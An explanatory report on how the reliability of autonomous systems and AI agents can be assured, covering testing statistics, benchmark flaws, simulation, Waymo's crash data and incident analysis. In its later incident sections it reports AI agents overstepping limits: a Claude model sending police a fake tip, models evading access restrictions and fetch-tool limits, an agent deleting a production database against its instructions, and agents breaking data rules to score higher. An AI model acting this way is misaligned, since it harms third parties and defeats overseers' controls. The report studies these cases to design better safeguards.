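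Programs improve as testers find and fix bugs, but developers may be unable to use that trend to establish high reliability because the testing would take too long. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely and run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. This time saving isn't available for a flight controller that processes ten inputs a second.

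Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They imagine an observer who knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of surviving another million.

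They apply the same reasoning to a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. Without other evidence, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the drone's update gate has accepted 50 planners and all were safe, the expected chance that the next one is safe is 51/52, or about 98%, which would be a poor basis for letting the gate work unsupervised.

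Cheaper computing has relaxed some of these limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that developers can now run far longer tests in simulation. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment works properly and whether the procedure for marking answers right or wrong is correct. They also argue that the strongest claim testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford. They reject the common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

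Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. In the United States in 2013, road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate was about the same as the rate for human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

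Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate matching that of human drivers. Road tests can therefore provide good evidence about frequent accidents long before they provide useful evidence about deaths.

### How prior evidence shortens a test

Kalra and Paddock base their calculation only on a car's mileage. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that developers have other evidence before they test on roads, such as the separate verification of a simple system that can stop the car. They use Bayesian inference, which starts with a degree of confidence in a claim and revises it as evidence arrives.

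Suppose the developers are 90% confident before road testing that their car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. For the other 10%, Zhao and colleagues make the most pessimistic assumption, that the car is only just worse than a human driver and so hard to detect as unsafe. The odds in favour of the safer car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. If p is the human death rate per mile, the worse car has a chance of about e^(−pn) of driving n miles without a death, while the safer car will almost certainly manage it. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

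The saving depends on the developers' initial confidence. Developers who start with only 10% confidence need 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock calculated. No amount of clean driving supports a claim stronger than the original goal, because the developers had no initial evidence for a stronger claim.

A death during testing also greatly increases the mileage required. To support a limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, developers with 90% initial confidence need about 190 million miles without a death. If one person dies during the test, they need 3.9 billion miles. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the paper's authors wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on initial confidence.

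Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much more testing the car needs if its developers change it after 69 million clean miles. If they are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million clean miles, and if they are 80% sure, another 170 million. The last figure is higher than the first version's total because the developers no longer have 90% confidence that the car meets the original goal and believe only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

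The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. They show that if the log records only that the monitor was wrong, and not which error it made, the resulting claim can be dangerously optimistic even if the assessor makes cautious assumptions to compensate. The drone company should therefore record missed people and false detections separately.

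### Why adaptive agents break the arithmetic

The 3/n bound requires independent trials, but an agent's trials often succeed for the same reason. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe the extreme case, in which the result of the first trial determines all the others. A system that fails with probability one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing the whole test, whether the test has ten trials or ten million. Similarly, if the company photographs 20 workers 50 times each, the 1,000 pictures may be worth little more than 20 trials. A test with no misses would then bound the miss rate at about 14%, not 0.3%.

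Even a small suspicion of this kind can matter. In Salako and Zhao's examples, assessors allow a 5% chance that one success makes the next more likely. Under the most pessimistic calculation consistent with that doubt, their confidence first rises as clean tests accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A long enough run of clean tests is better evidence that the tests are too easy, or that the checker misses failures, than that the system is extremely reliable.

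Real tasks may also differ from test tasks. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. In an experiment reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), AI agents used flights from 2005 and 2006 to improve a program that predicts which airline flights will leave late. On flights from 2007, the improved versions kept only a third of their gain.

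The mismatch between tests and real use is worse when a system can recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut emissions only during them, so more laboratory tests would not have revealed the problem. If a language model can tell an invented company with tidy files from a real one, and behaves differently as a result, then trials in which it behaves well do not establish an upper limit on how often it misbehaves in real use. An adaptive agent could also store clues about the tests in its memory. Developers can reduce this risk by building tests from real work, but they then have to stop the agent's actions from taking effect.

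Adaptation also keeps replacing the version that the developers tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Suppose the drone completes 1,000 flights without a breach while its planner goes through 20 versions, with 50 flights each. The upper bound on the breach rate is 0.3% if the company pools all the flights, but 6% if it counts only the current planner's flights. Pooling is justified only if no update made the planner worse, which is what the company wants to find out.

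An agent that adds to its memory after every task becomes a different system to test each time. The company can freeze the agent, test it and deploy it unchanged, or it can test the agent and its learning process as a single system. In the second case, each trial would start from the original version and simulate, for example, a month of flying and learning. After 300 such trials without a breach, the company could claim that fewer than 1% of month-long deployments would include one, if the simulated months resembled real ones. This method is slow, but it tests the system the company intends to use.

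### Small errors in long tasks

An agent's task may consist of dozens of steps, such as opening a file, calling a tool and sending a message. If each step succeeds with probability 95%, independently of the others, the chance of completing a 50-step task without a failure is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. At 99% per step, it is about 61%. To complete 99.9% of such tasks, the agent could fail at no more than about one step in 50,000, and the developers would need to test 150,000 steps without a failure to show that it meets that limit.

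Steps are rarely independent, however. An agent may notice a mistake, correct it and still complete the task. Failures may also cluster in a few tasks. If the agent fails at every step of one task in 20 and makes no errors in the others, its success rate per step is again 95%, but it completes 95% of its tasks. Agents with the same success rate per step can therefore complete very different shares of their tasks, so developers have to test whole tasks.

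### The same task, five times

Most published scores come from one attempt at each task, so they cannot show whether an agent would succeed again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 191 tasks. Of the tasks, 165 required research with a browser and other tools, and 26 came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service.

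If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency in all 15 models. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and over that time accuracy rose much more than reliability. Many models handled simulated tool failures well but did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

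An agent's average score can stay stable while its results on individual tasks change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on 32 programming test cases. The model's quality score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But it passed only 15 cases in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

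Some newer results are much better. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface. It solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none. A user could predict fairly well which of these tasks it would complete, so language-model agents aren't inevitably inconsistent. But by the exact version of the 3/n calculation, an agent that succeeds at a task five times out of five could still have a failure rate of up to 45% on that task. The experiment supports a claim about ordinary usefulness, but it is far too small to show that the agent meets a safety target.

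Comparisons based on only a few runs also establish little. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six agent-model combinations 52 times on the flight-delay task. Results varied more between identical runs of a typical combination than between the six averages. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. A developer would need about 39 to 113 runs of each to detect the differences they saw between agents.

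The same difficulty applies to an update gate, which will often accept a change that made the agent worse if it compares the old and new versions on a few runs.

### Faults in the tests

Running a faulty test more times does not correct it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular benchmarks for agents. In seven, an agent could succeed without the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, or fail despite having it. Seven had flawed methods for determining whether the agent had succeeded.

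The airline tasks in τ-bench included requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The benchmark counted an empty reply as a correct refusal, so an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38%, ahead of a GPT-4o-based agent at 35%. In another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks. Incomplete test programs in SWE-bench Verified put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order.

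Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look worse than they are. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found mistakes in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks significantly raised the agents' accuracy. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, since the benchmark no longer marked correct answers as wrong.

Many benchmarks now use a language model as the grader. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that up to one verdict in six changed when the same grader assessed the same work again. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average score, but they matter if a single serious failure should stop a deployment. When a grader read only the agent's own account of its work, not the code, scores rose to between 0.90 and 1.00.

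The 3/n bound can be adjusted for an imperfect grader. If the grader detects each failure independently with probability d, the bound becomes 3/(d·n), so a grader that catches half of all failures doubles the testing required. But if the grader can't detect one kind of failure, d is zero for that kind, and clean trials provide no evidence about it, however many are run. For example, a drone simulator that omits people behind crossarms can't detect failures involving them.

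### Measuring safety separately from success

A drone can do its job without being safe, or the reverse, so the company needs separate counts of completed work and safety breaches, and it shouldn't average them.

In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on how the agents could use the data. For example, some trained the program on data reserved for evaluating it. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, so a developer who chose a run by score alone would have picked one that broke the rules. Without them, the best result fell from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The starting program scored 0.715, so about half of the top run's apparent improvement came from breaking the rules.

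Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average. On the airline tasks, a language model checked each transcript for unauthorised changes, wrong payments, skipped identity checks and attempts to get round company policy. The newest models committed these violations much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

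Such results show progress, but five runs of 26 tasks make only 130 trials. For an agent that broke no rules in any of them, the upper bound on its violation rate would be about 2% if all the trials were independent, and about 11% if repeating a task added no new information. The safety score multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity, which the grader rates as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An incorrect refund of a large sum could receive a 1, so the scale could not rate a fatal accident as more severe.

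*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent does during a task. The drone, for example, may commit a breach halfway through a flight and still return with a full set of photographs and land safely.

### Conformal prediction

The drone's guarantee also assumes that the detector locates people to within 1 metre. A method called conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate an error margin for the next estimate, and it works even for a neural network that nobody can analyse.

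The company first measures the detector's error for n people whose true distance it knows, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. It then chooses an acceptable error probability α. The margin q is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the list, rounded up. With 99 measurements and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest error, which might be 0.8 metres. For each new person, the company reports the estimated distance plus or minus q. The method's coverage guarantee is:

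P(the true distance is within q of the estimate) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means the old errors and the new one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a sorted list of all 100 errors. It has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is at most 0.8 metres.

This guarantee holds even if nobody understands the system, but it is narrow. It covers one estimate, not the thousands that the detector makes during a flight, and it does not cover people whom the detector misses. A finite margin also requires at least 1/α − 1 measurements, where α is the error probability. An error probability of one in a million therefore requires about a million measurements, which is much the same barrier as in ordinary testing.

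The 95% is also an average over all situations. Suppose 90% of the measurements were taken in open fields, where the error stays within 0.8 metres 98% of the time, and 10% were taken near pylons, where it stays within 0.8 metres only 68% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%, even though the margin is unreliable for the people who work on the pylons.

An adaptive agent can break the guarantee by changing where its data come from. If an update makes the planner fly closer to the pylons, so that half of all sightings happen there, coverage drops to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 68%, or 83%. The detector and the margin haven't changed, but the new errors are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The planner can make matters worse by choosing whichever route has the largest estimated clearance, because this favours routes where the detector overestimates the distance.

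Statisticians have partial remedies. If the company knows how the mix of situations has changed, it can give more weight to the measurements taken near pylons. Other methods, which widen the margin after each error and narrow it after each success, can keep the long-run error rate close to α even when conditions change, but the errors may all come in the first flights after an update. Recalibrating from scratch restores the original guarantee until the next change, but it requires measurements from flights with the new planner. The company would have to make those flights where an error of several metres could not hurt anyone.

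## Simulation, operating records and incidents

In a simulator, a new planner can misjudge a distance by several metres without hurting anyone. The power company could simulate thousands of inspections overnight, but these are evidence about the real drone only if the simulator matches reality in the ways that affect safety. The company has to check this by comparing simulated flights with real ones.

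### How Waabi compares virtual trucks with real ones

Waabi, a Toronto company that develops software for self-driving trucks, has based much of its safety argument on such a comparison. TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports the company's claim that its simulator, Waabi World, is accurate enough to prove the trucks safe without long road trials. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, argues that road trials could not prove safety because the trucks spend hundreds of miles at a time on straight highways, where they meet too few dangerous situations by chance.

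In the Waabi World simulator, the software that drives the real trucks controls a virtual truck. The simulator sends the software artificial camera, radar and laser data, and imitates the truck's momentum, its gears and the tiny delays in its onboard computer.

Waabi checks its simulator, Waabi World, against full recordings of real drives. It loads the situation at one moment in a recording, runs the simulation and measures how far the simulated events diverge from the real ones. No simulator can follow real traffic for long, so Waabi resets the simulation to match the recording about every 20 seconds. It repeats this for thousands of excerpts, including lane changes, hard braking and oncoming traffic.

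Waabi reports that its simulator is 99.7% accurate. Urtasun explains that when a truck travels 30 metres in one second, the simulator predicts where everything will be to within 10 centimetres, an error of about 0.3%. The figure therefore describes how accurately the simulator predicts positions after one second of driving, not the share of dangerous situations that the truck handles safely.

A truck has about half a metre to spare on each side of a typical American highway lane, so an error of 10 centimetres is small. But if the error grew in proportion to distance, it would reach 2 metres by the end of a 20-second excerpt, and the simulation would no longer show whether the truck had stayed in its lane.

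TTNews also quotes Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the driverless-car company Wayve, who called a 99.7% match a strong result but said its significance was unclear because Waabi had shared no technical details. A safety assessor would need to know whether 10 centimetres is an average or a maximum. An average that small could include errors of several metres in a few excerpts, perhaps those with hard braking on a wet road. Wayve competes with Waabi and prefers to combine simulation with road tests, because real traffic produces spontaneous interactions that a simulator may not reproduce.

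### From an accurate simulator to a safety claim

Replaying recorded drives checks the simulator in situations that have already happened, but Waabi needs the simulator most for situations its trucks have rarely or never encountered. Urtasun's example is a mattress flying off the back of another truck. Waabi has few real events like this to compare with its simulations, so it has to assume that a simulator accurate in ordinary traffic is also accurate in these rare situations.

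If a new software version brakes earlier than the old one did, the driver behind may react in a way that the recording does not contain. The simulator then needs a model of how people drive, and a close match on the old recording is only indirect evidence that this model is right.

A developer also needs to know how often each situation occurs. If the truck meets situation s at a rate of fₛ per mile, and crashes in a fraction pₛ of those encounters, its overall crash rate per mile is:

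R = Σ fₛ · pₛ

A simulator can estimate pₛ, the probability of a crash in situation s, but fₛ, the frequency of that situation, has to come from data on real roads. Suppose a truck meets flying debris once in 100,000 miles and crashes in one of every 1,000 simulated encounters. Debris then causes one crash per 100 million miles. If debris is really ten times as common, the true rate is one per 10 million miles, even though the simulation was correct. A situation that nobody thought to simulate adds nothing to the calculated rate, however many crashes it causes.

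Simulation is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system demonstrated only 6 of the 14 driving skills assessed and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe situations. A small inaccuracy in the simulator could not account for a gap that large, but it could undermine a claim that a truck is slightly safer than a human driver.

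The drone company can allow for simulator errors it has measured. If replayed flights show that the simulator's clearance figures are off by up to half a metre, the company can require 10.5 metres in simulation instead of 10. It would have to repeat the comparison after each update, because a planner that learns in the simulator may start to choose manoeuvres for which the simulator overestimates clearance.

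### Where Waabi's launch stands

Waabi's driverless launch is later than planned. FreightWaves' *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation* reported that Waabi aimed to have fully driverless trucks by the end of 2025 and was offering regulators access to its simulator. In October 2025, the company ran trucks with nobody on board, but only on a closed course in Phoenix. Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025) explains that these trucks needed backup steering, braking, power and computers, as well as a program to watch for faults, a job the person in the cab had done before. A close match between simulated and real trajectories is not evidence that this equipment works.

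In June 2026, Waabi announced that it had moved its software to a Volvo truck without retraining or extra data (Roberts, 2026, *Waabi, Volvo Claim Breakthrough in Scaling Autonomous Trucking*). Three months later, chief operating officer Lior Ron said that the system was ready but that Volvo still had to finish validating the truck. Ron expected deployment in Texas by early 2027 (Riehl, 2026, *Waabi COO says company's autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*).

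Commercial work began sooner. On October 5, Volvo (2026) announced the start of autonomous operation in Texas for a first customer, Warp. On December 2, Waabi said its trucks were already carrying materials to a data-centre site in West Texas. Cole (2026) calls the trucks autonomous in *Waabi's autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas* but does not say whether a person still rides in the cab. A truck can drive itself under supervision, so these deliveries do not show that Waabi has launched driverless trucks on public roads.

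### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's robotaxis have a much longer record. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads:

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
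|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard technique for counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as known. A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have a 2.5% chance of recording three or fewer. Since 8.8 is 15% of the 58 expected at the human rate, the data support a reduction of at least 85%.

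The figures for human drivers come from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

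The comparison also has to use the same unit for human drivers and robotaxis. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi with one crash in 100 miles has the same rate as each driver, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash in 200 miles. Waymo avoids this mistake by counting crashed vehicles in both groups.

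Waymo analyses its own record, but it publishes the data and other researchers have found similar results. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They counted 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars that they judged serious enough for the police to normally record. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a rate 68% below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

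Insurance claims show a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. Newer vehicles alone therefore do not explain the difference.

### One average, several cities and many software versions

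Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have had fewer injury crashes, on average, than human drivers on the same city streets, but the difference varies widely by city. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles. Most of this gap comes from the human rate, which was 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates were 0.67 and 0.86, respectively.

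A city's record can also look better than the evidence justifies. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have had a 15% chance of having none. Austin was the only city in the IIHS study where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's newer figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they measure a different outcome and cover many more miles.

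The record does not cover conditions the cars have seldom driven in. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has too few miles on them, and none of its five cities gets much snow. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* treats the move to a new operating domain as a problem for insurers, who must decide how much a record from one place should count towards the price of cover in another.

Waymo's driving record also provides little evidence about very rare events. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its fleet has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. By the 3/n rule, a type of crash that has never happened in 271 million miles could still happen as often as about once every 90 million miles, roughly the distance the fleet drove in the first half of 2026.

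Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. The overall safety figure could therefore stay high even if the newest release had lost nearly all the safety benefit. If a new release was as dangerous as a human driver and drove 10 million miles before anyone noticed, it would cause about two serious crashes, and the overall reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 95% to about 92%.

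Waymo tests each new version against a set of criteria before deployment. It does not use the total to approve a release, but treats the road record as a later check on whether those tests are working. This is reasonable, since a long run of good releases is some evidence for the process that approved them, as it was for the drone's update gate. The evidence is weaker if the process changed during that run.

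### Recalls and investigations

Crash records omit dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to correct their software. The school district in Austin reported that Waymo cars had continued to pass its buses illegally after the company installed a fix. The National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

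NHTSA opened another investigation that month after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. An earlier recall, in May 2025, covered about 1,200 cars whose software did not reliably avoid gates, chains and similar barriers.

These cases can occur even when the average crash rate is low. Every car running the same software can repeat the same mistake whenever the same situation arises, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary. An investigator can identify such a fault from a handful of videos, long before it changes the injury statistics. Crash records also leave out a stalled taxi that delays an ambulance if nothing hits the taxi, a gap that the San Francisco blackout exposed.

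### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Software agents have no comparable record of miles and crashes, so most public evidence about their failures comes from individual incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

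The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

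The missing limit was therefore a ban on form submissions, enforced outside the model. Web browsers normally use one type of request to read a page and another to submit a form. A filter between the agent and the internet could have allowed only the first type, which would have stopped the tip regardless of the model's output. Such a filter is a small program, so developers could prove that it never lets the second type through. The proof would not cover badly designed websites that change their records when they receive a request to read a page.

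Anthropic could also have found the problem in a test, by running the task on copies of real websites and checking what the model submitted. Monitoring came too late. Philadelphia police criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

In the cases involving restricted data and the page-fetching tool, the models got around existing limits. A proof that a tool opens only approved addresses, for instance, would be little use if the tool checked a shortened link but not the page it led to. According to a Korean summary of the report, posted on the developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", because the model could not finish its task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions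 might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and automatic filters.

Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This prevents a repeat during tests but makes the tests less like the work customers give the models.

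### A company database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When its login details did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token, a digital key that lets a program send commands, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but it also gave full control over stored data. A single command deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept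 in the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

Railway did not restrict tokens to particular tasks or environments, its API did not require confirmation, and PocketOS had no recent backup elsewhere. The safeguards that did exist failed. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and Cursor advertised protections for live systems. Railway also gave users 48 hours to reverse deletions, but only those made through its website. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the agent used an older interface that deleted data immediately.

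Railway later recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs. Tom's Hardware reports that the company was also reconsidering how it limits tokens. The delay makes the same mistake reversible, though it does not make the agent less likely to repeat it.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. This answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The command record and the token's permissions are better evidence, and they are enough to identify the missing limits.

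Testing the agent would probably not have prevented the loss. If it made this mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would have missed it about 90% of the time. Testing the limits on its access would have been far easier, because one attempt to delete a dummy volume with the web-address token would have revealed both the excessive permissions and the lack of a delay before deletion. Railway's chief executive told Crane that the company had tests for this kind of event, but those tests evidently did not prevent this one.

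PocketOS could also have tried to prove that the agent could not delete live data, by listing every token it might find and checking every command that each token allowed. With accurate permissions, the check would have failed and exposed the dangerous token. But Crane, the founder, believed that the token could only manage web addresses. If the environment model had contained the same mistake, the proof would have succeeded even though the agent could delete live data.

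| Incident | Missing limit | Limit that failed | What could have covered it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | An enforced ban on submitting forms | Monitoring, which was too slow | A trial on copied websites, or a proved filter on outgoing requests |
| Evasion of access restrictions | An enforced rule to stop when a restriction blocks the task | The restrictions themselves | Trials with obstacles that the agent must not get around |
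| Deleted database | Narrow token permissions, confirmation and a separate backup | Written instructions, and a delay that covered only the website | One trial deletion, or a proof using the token's real permissions |

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

A single incident refutes a claim that something cannot happen, and a good incident report describes the sequence of events in enough detail for other developers to prevent it. Calculating how often such incidents happen also requires a complete count of them and the number of occasions on which one could have occurred.

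A developer with full access to its own records can still miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

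Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither figure is the rate at which Claude breaks into systems, because the 481 million transcripts include many in which it had no opportunity to do so, and the 141,000 come from tests that asked it to attack computers. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner, so they may reflect one mistake in how those tests were set up.

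Incident counts can rise while a system becomes safer. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell. A rate per mile is useful only if the incidents and the miles come from the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles for self-driving cars, but warns that the incidents come from several jurisdictions while the miles come only from California. The incidents also include near misses and software faults that a human driver would never report to the police.

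Public reports of agent failures are also biased towards serious incidents, because a deleted database is more likely to attract attention than a deleted test file. The number of reports could fall because agents have improved or because their owners have stopped checking for failures.

The drone company can avoid some of these problems by deciding before the first flight what to record. Each time a person comes within 40 metres of a drone, the company should log the planner version and the smallest distance between the person and the drone, even if nothing goes wrong. If a drone later comes within four metres of a walker, the company will know how many similar encounters it has logged with that planner version. It will still need someone on the ground to record the people the detector misses.

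## Safety cases and certification in aviation, medicine and road transport

The power company now has a proof for its drone's monitor, trials of the person detector, a flight simulator and a log of encounters. None of these alone establishes the drone's guarantee, so the company has to show a regulator how they support it in combination. Developers do this with an assurance case, called a safety case when the claims concern safety.

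### A short safety case for the drone

An assurance case begins with one broad claim. The developers break it into narrower claims until they can support each with a proof, a test or a record, and they explain why the narrower claims together establish the broad one. Many companies draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence, assumptions and operating conditions.

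Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, give the example of a heating system with a control function and a monitoring function. Simulation supports the claim that the control function is safe, and tests support the same claim about the monitoring function. A formal proof supports a third claim, that the two functions are independent. If they were not independent, one fault could disable both, and the first two claims would not show that the heating system is safe.

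A good safety case also lists its defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. The broad claim for the drone is its guarantee that, in the stated environment, it stays at least 10 metres from every person, with a probability of at least 99.9% over 1,000 flights.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
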